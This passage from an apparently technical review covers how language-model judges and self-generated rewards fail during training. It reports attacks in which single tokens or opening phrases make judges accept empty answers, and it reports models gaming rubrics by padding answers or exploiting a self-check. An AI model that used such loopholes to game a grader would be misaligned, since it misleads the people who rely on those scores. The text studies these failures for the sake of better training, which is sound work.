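Some judges mark a response correct even when it contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that a single symbol or the opening words of a solution could be enough, even with leading models of the time. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), such strings succeeded on average 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1.

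The problem persists, but its severity varies widely between judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used 471 mathematics problems to test small judges that compare an answer with a reference. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Another accepted each of the 14 strings they tried on at most 0.4% of the problems. The first judge's 97.9% accuracy on an ordinary test did not reveal its weakness, because ordinary test sets contain few answers like these. A learner that writes such answers during training may still learn to exploit the error.

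Judges of code make similar mistakes. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), one trained model produced 36,051 answers that contained either no code or code that Python could not parse. A strong judge that was given the problem and a reference solution approved 60.56% of them. A parser would have rejected all of them with very little compute, so developers have good reason to run simple rule-based checks before they use a language-model judge.

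### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A bad answer can get a high score because the judge misapplies a good rubric, or because it correctly applies a rubric that leaves out something important. In the burn example, a judge would misapply the rubric if it gave the 5 points for running water to an answer that never says how long to use it. The rubric also penalises ice but doesn't mention butter, which is bad for burns, so a judge that applies it correctly will give a perfect 1 to an answer that includes all three pieces of good advice and also recommends butter.

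Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two causes in an experiment with medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited the model with meeting. On the medical questions with the weak judge, all three leading models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Both judges gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied statements as explicit, or accepted a related point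 in place of the required one.

To find the faults in the rubrics, the team had the same three leading models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, sometimes with the rubric and sometimes without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality also declined, though by less than half as much as it did with the weak judge.

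The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts a good answer should contain. During training, the model met more of the criteria that rewarded inclusion and slightly fewer of those that checked for errors or unwanted content, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The researchers point out that this is a correlation, and they didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would have avoided the decline. They also ran each configuration only once, and the leading models they used as a reference can be wrong.

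A rubric can favour longer answers even if the judge has no preference for length. If every additional fact can earn credit and few criteria penalise padding, a longer answer is more likely to score well.

### Whether agreement with people is the right standard

Developers usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard, though an expensive one. For many open-ended tasks, there seems to be no other possible standard. For example, whether an explanation is helpful depends on the people who need it. Other models are a poor substitute for people because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

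Even if people are the right standard, a measure of agreement can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 cases, it gave the same score as the human experts on 80% of them, but it matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it must have matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, the comparison isn't a clean test of agreement with people, because the scores for those 39 cases came from another model, which Wahi's team had tuned to match the experts.

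Wahi also reports that four rounds of changes to the rubric's definitions and rules did not improve the judge. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised the number of matches from 23 to 28 of the 54. In one case, the judge had identified code that silently discarded every error but praised it as a safety feature. A more detailed rubric may not help much if the judge detects a fault but misjudges its importance.

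Agreement also looks better than it is if some of it would happen by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, the judge with the highest kappa in *Reliability without Validity* agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which is likely to account for much of the rest.

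A more basic objection is that people don't always prefer the correct answer. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which records which answer was objectively correct. A developer who chose it for its agreement with people would get a poor judge of mathematics. The people who supply the labels may also lack the expertise to recognise the best work. Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on those labels has the same limit, so they used published experts as the standard instead.

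The right standard therefore depends on what the judge is for. If an answer can be right or wrong, a carefully checked answer key is better than a poll, and people's effort is better spent writing the key. If the aim is to please readers, agreement with those readers is a sensible test, as long as the test cases weren't used to tune the judge. Even then, the target is below 100%. The three leading models in the rubric experiment agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, and a judge that matched one grader much more closely would mostly be copying that person's habits.

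## Judging without any outside answer: agreement, confidence and self-checking

Answer keys, tests, rubrics and human comparisons all give a judge information that the learner didn't produce. Many problems have none of these, and people can't easily write an answer key for problems they can't solve, so developers have tried to base the reward on the learner's own outputs. This can work only if a model can find some of its own errors without seeing the right answer.

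The model can get some evidence by comparing its own answers. If it answers 24 on one attempt at the question about the divisors of 360 and 20 on the next, at least one answer must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Votes, confidence and explicit checks

A *majority vote* treats the model's most common answer as if it were the reference answer. A program draws N attempts at a question, with final answers a₁ to a_N, and gives attempt i the reward

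rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose eight attempts give 24 three times, 20 twice, and 16, 18 and 30 once each. The program gives the three attempts that produced 24 a reward of 1 because 24 is the most common answer, without checking whether it is correct. If 20 had come up four times, the program would have rewarded 20 instead.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities with which the model writes its tokens. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the *entropy* at that point in the answer is

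H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The reward is minus the average entropy over the whole answer. *Self-certainty* instead measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

C = Σ (1/V) ln((1/V) / p(v))

The reward is the average of C over the answer. With a two-token vocabulary, a 50–50 choice has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0, while a 90–10 choice has an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists ten published variants of vote and confidence rewards.

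In an *explicit check*, the model reads the question and one of its own answers, works through them, and gives a verdict:

r = 1 if the model judges the answer correct, and 0 otherwise

Votes and confidence scores only measure how likely a model already is to give an answer, because counting answers or averaging probabilities does no further work on the problem. An explicit check is a new computation, so its result can contradict the answer. Suppose a model is asked how many divisors 360 has, and answers 20 after factorising 360 as 2⁴ × 3 × 5. Multiplying the factors back together gives 240, which shows that the factorisation is wrong. If the model instead judges its answer without any working, the verdict may just reflect how likely it already was to give that answer.

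### Why checking might be easier than producing

The case for self-checking rests on four premises:

- Checking a candidate answer takes less work than finding one.
- The model can do this easier work reliably.
- The model's mistakes in checking differ from its mistakes in answering.
- The model's answers vary, and some of them are right.

If all four hold, the model's verdicts favour right answers over wrong ones, and training on them should make right answers more common. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on self-improvement, points out that selection cannot improve a model that always gives its single most probable answer.

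Factorisation satisfies the first premise. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A proof satisfies it too, because a reader can confirm that each step follows without having to come up with it. But the second premise is less secure for a proof in ordinary language. If a model recognises a valid step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a valid 50-step proof only 61% of the time.

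The question about 360 barely satisfies the first premise if the model gives only a number, because checking the answer 24 means counting the divisors again. A full solution is easier to check, since the model can test the factorisation and the final multiplication separately.

It is hard to know whether the second premise holds for a subtle essay. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to reproduce it. They call this an aesthetic gap, distinct from the computational gap in a task such as factorisation and the factual gap between recognising a fact and recalling it. But no calculation can settle whether an essay is subtle or merely obscure, and a model that confuses the two when it writes may also confuse them when it judges.

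*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried self-judging on such tasks. The model wrote four responses to each request and compared every pair several times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. Each response earned a reward based on how many comparisons it won, and each verdict earned a reward if it agreed with the overall ranking. After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses a language model as the judge, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, so its judgements contained some useful information. But the reward for verdicts measures only consistency, so a model that always preferred flattering responses could still earn that reward in full.

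A shared misconception violates the third premise. For example, a model that has learned not to count 1 as a divisor will answer 23. It will probably give that answer on most attempts, with high confidence, and make the same mistake when it checks, so agreement, confidence and self-checking will all reward the wrong answer.

### What the measurements show

Researchers call the advantage of checking answers over producing them the *generation–verification gap*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts the gap as positive if the answer a judge picks from several is right more often than the answers are on average. A majority vote counts as a judge under this definition, and its gap was positive on three of the paper's test sets. Voting involves no checking, so a positive gap doesn't prove that the model can check its work.

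The vote helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways it can fail. The model may be more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, or the right answer may be the most likely but not the most common in the sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 11 attempts is wrong about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 2% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, going from 11 attempts to 101 raises the vote's error rate from about 75% to about 98%.

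Taking more votes reduces only sampling error. Without outside information, a program generally can't identify the questions on which the model favours a wrong answer, because a large wrong majority looks the same as a large right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majorities that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty, so the vote is least reliable on the problems for which people are least likely to have an answer key. The paper proposes weighting the votes by the results of checks with outside tools.

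Davidson and colleagues studied the gap between confirming a fact and producing it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that they knew exactly what the models had read. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the answers more than their ability to confirm them. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models could also confirm some of the less widely reported real share prices and basketball scores that they couldn't produce.

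But Davidson and colleagues also found a case where models were worse at checking answers than at giving them. After the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when questioned but confirmed both the new and the old one when asked to check. The training text never said that the old answer had become false, and real news reports often don't either.

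### Training a model to check its work

If checking is a separate skill, developers can train it separately. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training to solve problems with training that rewarded models only for judging their own solutions correctly. Both used the same mathematics problems and lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives the models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model size, in parameters | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
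|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems didn't reliably improve checking, though it improved the largest model's checking almost as much as training to check did. But models trained only to check solved about as many problems, on average over six benchmarks, as models trained to solve them: 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest model trained to check also used only about a quarter as many tokens. The researchers think it had become better at recognising when a solution was probably wrong and needed checking.

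The models still learned to check from an answer key, however. Without a key, the model's own opinion has to supply the reward.

### Majority-vote training

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as a reward in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers to establish the majority, and a GRPO update uses 32 of them. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

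Some of these gains may have come from better-presented answers instead of better reasoning. The same training shortened the average answer of a smaller model from the same family from 2,339 tokens to 624 on the easiest MATH-500 problems. Before training, many of its answers had probably been cut off at the 3,072-token limit.

Zuo and colleagues also asked how training could work on AIME 2024, where the majority was right on only 37% of the problems at first. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. For example, if the right answer is 24 but the vote picks 20, an attempt that answers 18 correctly gets a reward of 0. The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right only about 13% of the time before training. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything.

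### Why these rewards sharpen what the model already believes

He and colleagues worked out what repeated majority votes do to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training ran until it had maximised the reward minus this penalty, the new probability p′ would satisfy

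p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and a wrong answer starts with a probability of 40%, ahead of the right answer at 30%. After one round, the wrong answer has a probability of 57%. After ten rounds, it has 99.9%, and the right answer has less than 0.1%. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, the right answer would have reached 99.9%.

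Real training takes only a small step towards this optimum in each round. He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving the initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes and every update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards they study and conclude that all these methods *sharpen* the model's initial distribution of answers. In an experiment with a confidence reward, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident.

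This argument treats each problem separately, so it implies that voted accuracy can't improve. Yet majority-vote training raised the voted accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, with 64 votes per problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this gain by considering all the problems in an update together. The problems share the model's parameters, so a problem's own votes cause less than 1% of the change in its output. Other problems can therefore correct a wrong majority, unless the wrong votes all push in the same direction, as they might with a shared misconception.

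### Performance rises and then falls

Sharing parameters doesn't make the gains last. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes in some runs and true answers in others for comparison. At first, training on votes worked as well as training on true answers, or better. Then accuracy fell while the reward from the vote kept rising, because the model's answers agreed with each other more often but were right less often. The team tested five rewards based on votes or confidence, with many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings they found failed after about 1,000 steps.

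The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, since a model can predict repeated text with great confidence.

The timing of the collapse depended strongly on the starting model. He and colleagues counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which happens when nearly all the answers agree and are wrong. Under the same settings, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The researchers recommend this count for choosing a model to train without an answer key, but as they define it, measuring it requires the true answers.

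Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that the starting model matters. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, and only models specialised in mathematics improved lastingly with majority votes. A Llama model that had failed with majority votes could benefit from them after further training on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and it benefited more if it was first trained on extra mathematical text.

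Average scores can also hide worse performance on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), majority-vote training made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, while it learned to solve only 0.2%. Its average accuracy stayed about level or rose slightly, presumably because it became more consistent on problems it already tended to get right. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

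When He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In a harder test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to these problems, yet it improved on two other sets of competition problems. They argue that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without much change to its general behaviour. The threshold probably depends on the model and the length of training.

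### Collapse through coupling

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why more problems should make training less stable, which the one-problem argument doesn't explain. The model has N problems, each with two possible answers and its own parameter. One shared parameter pushes all the problems towards the same answer. In a language model, this shared influence might be a preference for a particular number or format.

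Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets signal from all the problems. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so a small shared bias has more time to grow. The bias grows while the problems are undecided, which in the simplest version means that the model gives its preferred answer less than 79% of the time. Training collapses if the bias becomes strong enough to change answers before the problems settle. The critical number of problems is roughly

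N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the random bias at the start, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G measures how much room for growth the initial uncertainty leaves. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. This is close to the range where He and colleagues saw the change, but the match means little, because Ding chose the value of λ.

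The initial majority was right on 80% of the problems in these simulations, so collapse can happen even when most majority answers start out correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majorities as the main cause of collapse and proposes obtaining true labels for a few carefully chosen problems. The two explanations are compatible, because a growing shared bias produces wrong majorities, and rewarding those majorities strengthens the bias.

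Ding also trained small neural networks to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version was designed to cancel any change that pushed all answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added back a shared influence on the answers, the collapses returned, and a strong enough influence made almost every run collapse. This is good evidence that the shared influence causes collapse in these networks.

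The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Forecasts from measurements of the initial networks were right 71% of the time, no better than forecasting that every run would collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for giving both answers equally often. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

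### Whether an explicit check avoids the collapse

He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 28 make 52 as 4 × 6 + 28. They trained two models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the check. They then recovered, and more than half of them were right from then on. The share of puzzles solved kept rising, and both models did much better than with an entropy reward.

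Self-checking didn't collapse in this experiment, but Countdown is close to the ideal case for it. Finding a solution takes a search, while checking one takes a few lines of arithmetic, and a wrong solution rarely looks right once the model has done the sum. The result is weak evidence that self-checking would work for essays or for facts the model has learned wrongly. Even on Countdown, the smaller model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

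### Asking whether a second model is surprised

Another way to avoid rewarding a model for its own opinion is to use a different model's opinion. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward an answer if a second model finds it unsurprising. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T to a question x, the reward in its simplest form is

r = (1/T) Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

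where q is the probability that the second model gives to each token after reading the question and the answer so far. The second model doesn't write a verdict or need any training as a judge. In their main experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi gave each token its own reward, so training could favour some parts of an answer over others.

Researchers trained small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to follow open-ended instructions. Voting among answers doesn't help with such tasks because two good answers rarely match. Two language-model judges compared the models' answers from before and after training. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of these comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

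Part of the gain didn't require a trained second model. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the second model with a network whose parameters were random, the trained model still beat its original version in 55.8% of comparisons. With real second models, the win rate rose to between about 59% and 70%, and more capable ones generally gave better results. When the model being trained also served as the second model, the rate was 63%, so using a separate model seems to have helped.

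This reward still only reflects what a model has already learned. Both models may assign a high probability to a common misconception, particularly if they learned from similar text, while a correct but unusual answer gets a low score. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising an answer is, not whether it is correct, and that a model could drift towards the second model's style. They saw no such drift, but they didn't test long training runs, and long training led to the collapse in the experiments with votes and confidence.

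## Which errors in a judge mislead the learner

A judge can get 20% of its verdicts wrong and still train a model almost as well as a perfect judge would. Another judge can start out with very few wrong verdicts and ruin the model. Four properties of a faulty judge help to explain the difference:

- Error rate: how often its verdicts are wrong.
- Direction: whether it mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. A judge that gives graded scores is *optimistic* if its scores are too high on average and *pessimistic* if they are too low.
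- *Selection error*: the probability that it prefers the worse of two outcomes, with a tie counting as half.
- *Error coherence*: how far its errors on different problems push the learner in the same direction.

A judge can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. Suppose a judge marks essays out of 100 and always gives 10 points too many. The judge is optimistic, but its selection error is zero because it still ranks the better essay higher. The extra points don't affect GRPO's advantages, so the model learns what it would have learned from correct marks. A judge that gives every essay 70 may be closer to the correct marks, but its selection error is 0.5 and the model learns nothing from it.

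### Random errors

Suppose a judge flips each pass/fail verdict with probability ε, whatever the question or the answer. A right answer then earns 1 − ε on average, and a wrong one earns ε. If r is the correct reward, the average reward is

ε + (1 − 2ε) r

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the correct advantage multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If the judge flips 20% of its verdicts (ε = 0.2), the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. In a group with one right answer out of eight, the right answer's average advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.525, and each wrong answer's goes from −0.125 to −0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, changes the factor.

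The calculation holds only on average. When 20% of verdicts are flipped, about one in six groups of eight has no wrong verdicts, so the learner needs many groups for the errors to cancel.

If the judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share n of the right ones, the factor becomes 1 − f − n. *Checking the Checkers* identifies this as Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. When the factor is zero, the learner gets no useful signal, and when it is negative, the learner moves away from right answers. For a pass/fail judge with random errors, the selection error is (f + n)/2, so the factor equals 1 minus twice the selection error.

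In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 1% gave almost half of the rewards to wrong answers. The factor there is 0.99, so these errors should do little harm to training if they are random. Random false positives fall on many different wrong answers, and each of those passes only 1% of the time, while the right answer always passes. If the judge instead accepts one particular wrong answer every time, that answer earns as much as the right one, and more training doesn't help.

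Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they chose groups of answers at random and reversed every test result in them. This reverses the sign of each advantage, even after division by the standard deviation, so the factor of 1 − 2ε is exact for these errors, apart from the effects of a formatting penalty and the limit on each update. Training with correct results raised the average test score of the model Qwen3 8B from 0.487 to 0.890. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of 0.890 with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2 points lower with 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above.

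These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the experiment did not test a judge that always makes the same mistake on the same problem.

Random errors did more harm when they affected individual answers than when they affected whole groups. With the results of 10% of groups reversed, the best score in training averaged 0.891, compared with 0.900 for correct results. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854, though each of these figures comes from only two runs. A likely reason is that separate errors create reward differences between equally correct answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards and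 no update, but reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

### Errors that push the same way

A real judge's errors are rarely random. For example, a judge that scores long answers too low makes related mistakes on many problems, and these are less likely to cancel out than unrelated ones.

Suppose each problem in an update contributes a push of size 1 in the right direction and an error of size 2. With 100 problems, the correct pushes add up to 100. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 20. If they all point the same way, they add up to 200. Using 10,000 problems reduces the unrelated errors from a fifth of the total correct push to a fiftieth, but errors that all point the same way remain twice as large as the correct push.

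Wilson and colleagues use this idea to split the update from a faulty judge into two parts:

G_judge = (1 − β) G_true + E

G_true is the update that correct verdicts would give, and E is the part of the faulty update perpendicular to G_true. *Shrinkage*, written β, is the fraction of the correct update that goes missing, and it acts much like a smaller step size. *Misdirection* is the size of E relative to G_true, and it changes what the model learns. Random flips at rate ε cause a shrinkage of 2ε, and their misdirection averages out as the number of problems in the update grows. Coherent errors leave some misdirection no matter how many problems the update includes.

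To test this, the team took a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to 636 mathematics problems and changed only the verdicts. In one version, they flipped verdicts at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a single rule, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates have the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

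| Verdicts flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 are sampling error, and the estimate for 30% random flips was too noisy for a confidence interval. The difference is still large. Random flips left the update's direction intact, while the common rule removed most of the agreement with the correct update at 20% and turned the update slightly against it at 30%.

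But keeping the right direction at each step doesn't guarantee a model as good as one trained with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also compared training a 4-billion-parameter model with majority-vote rewards, whose errors had little coherence, and training it with correct answers. After 20 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 votes per problem had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct answers. If unrelated errors in each update had caused the gap, doubling the number of problems per update should have closed it at step 10, but it didn't. The errors at successive steps shared a small common direction, so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but the team can't fully explain the gap.

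In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept the error rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared an error. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications with a judge that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem. At the start, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When the judge accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0%, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

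The number of problems that share an error matters because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. If the judge accepts 11 as an answer to one multiplication and rejects it for the other 63, those rejections make 11 less likely for all 64. If the judge accepts 11 for every problem, no rejections make it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

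How far the learner is misled depends heavily on the training settings. In ten runs with the shared wrong answer, between 2% and 56% of accepted answers were wrong by the end. Tripling the step size raised that share in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, and with the largest steps even errors confined to one problem grew. Li and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why leaky tests did so little harm in Zhang's experiment, where the errors differed from problem to problem. Nobody has yet measured error coherence in that experiment.

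### How often the judge prefers the worse outcome

Coherence is hard to measure without computing the model's updates, but a developer can estimate selection error before training. This requires only a set of outcome pairs in which the better outcome is known.

Arunkumar and colleagues had such pairs because their task was to explain rule-based decisions, and a program can calculate the exact quality of any such explanation. An explanation scores well if it cites the facts that decided the case and leaves out the rest. The team made this exact judge worse in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each version, using the exact judge to track true quality. The model's explanations scored 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

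| Judge | Fault | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited facts | 0.504 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts irrelevant facts if the cited facts settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Checks for missing facts but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.69 |
| Random misreading | Gets wrong whether a fact was cited, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.68, 0.65 |
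| Language model | Reads the explanation with a language model | 0.090 | 0.87 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023 or 0.042 for two of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses facts of the same kind | 0.030 | 0.84, 0.81 |

The sufficiency judge gave the trained model's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when three had decided the case. This judge can't detect padding, because adding irrelevant facts to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

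The judge with outdated rules was just as inaccurate, but in a different way. By the end of training, its scores were more than 0.3 too low, yet the model trained with it did about as well as one trained with the exact judge. The scores were still nearly always in the right order, and group-relative training depends mostly on order.

The decision-only judge had the highest selection error but didn't do the most damage. It rewarded explanations for stating the right decision, and nearly all of them did, so the answers in a group usually got the same reward and 137 of the 150 updates had no effect on the model. A high selection error does harm only if the judge's scores differ enough to change the model. The team compared the damage with selection error multiplied by the share of updates that had any effect. This product fitted the results closely, but the team worked out the relationship after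 seeing them.

The size of the loss did not replicate. In the original runs, the sufficiency judge lowered true quality by 0.218 compared with the exact judge. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096. All ten losses were positive and seven were more than two standard errors above zero, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure for this task. The team tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for them.

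Selection error may also explain why a judge's agreement with experts is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubric rewards from judges of very different prices. Three leading models then scored the results. Models trained with the judge Gemma 4 26B scored, on average, within 1.0 percentage point of those trained with the best judge. Choosing the cheapest reasonably accurate judge gave results within 2.7 points. The first choice cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% compared with the leading models, and the second cut it by 99.7% but fell 6.2 points behind on one medical test.

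The judges that agreed most with the leading models didn't always produce the best training results. GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more than Grok 4.20 did, yet an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on that medical test after training with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 after training with Grok. The researchers point out that their agreement measure counts every criterion equally, whereas the reward gives criteria different weights and GRPO then compares answers within a group. A judge can therefore make many mistakes on minor criteria and still rank the answers correctly.

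Training with LFM2 24B as the judge, which had the lowest agreement of the examples the paper discusses, left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge also lowered scores, even though its agreement was about as high as Gemma 4 26B's. The evidence for cheap judges is also weaker because the team chose the recommended judges after seeing the training results, and because the leading models that scored those results may share biases with the judges.

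### False positives and false negatives

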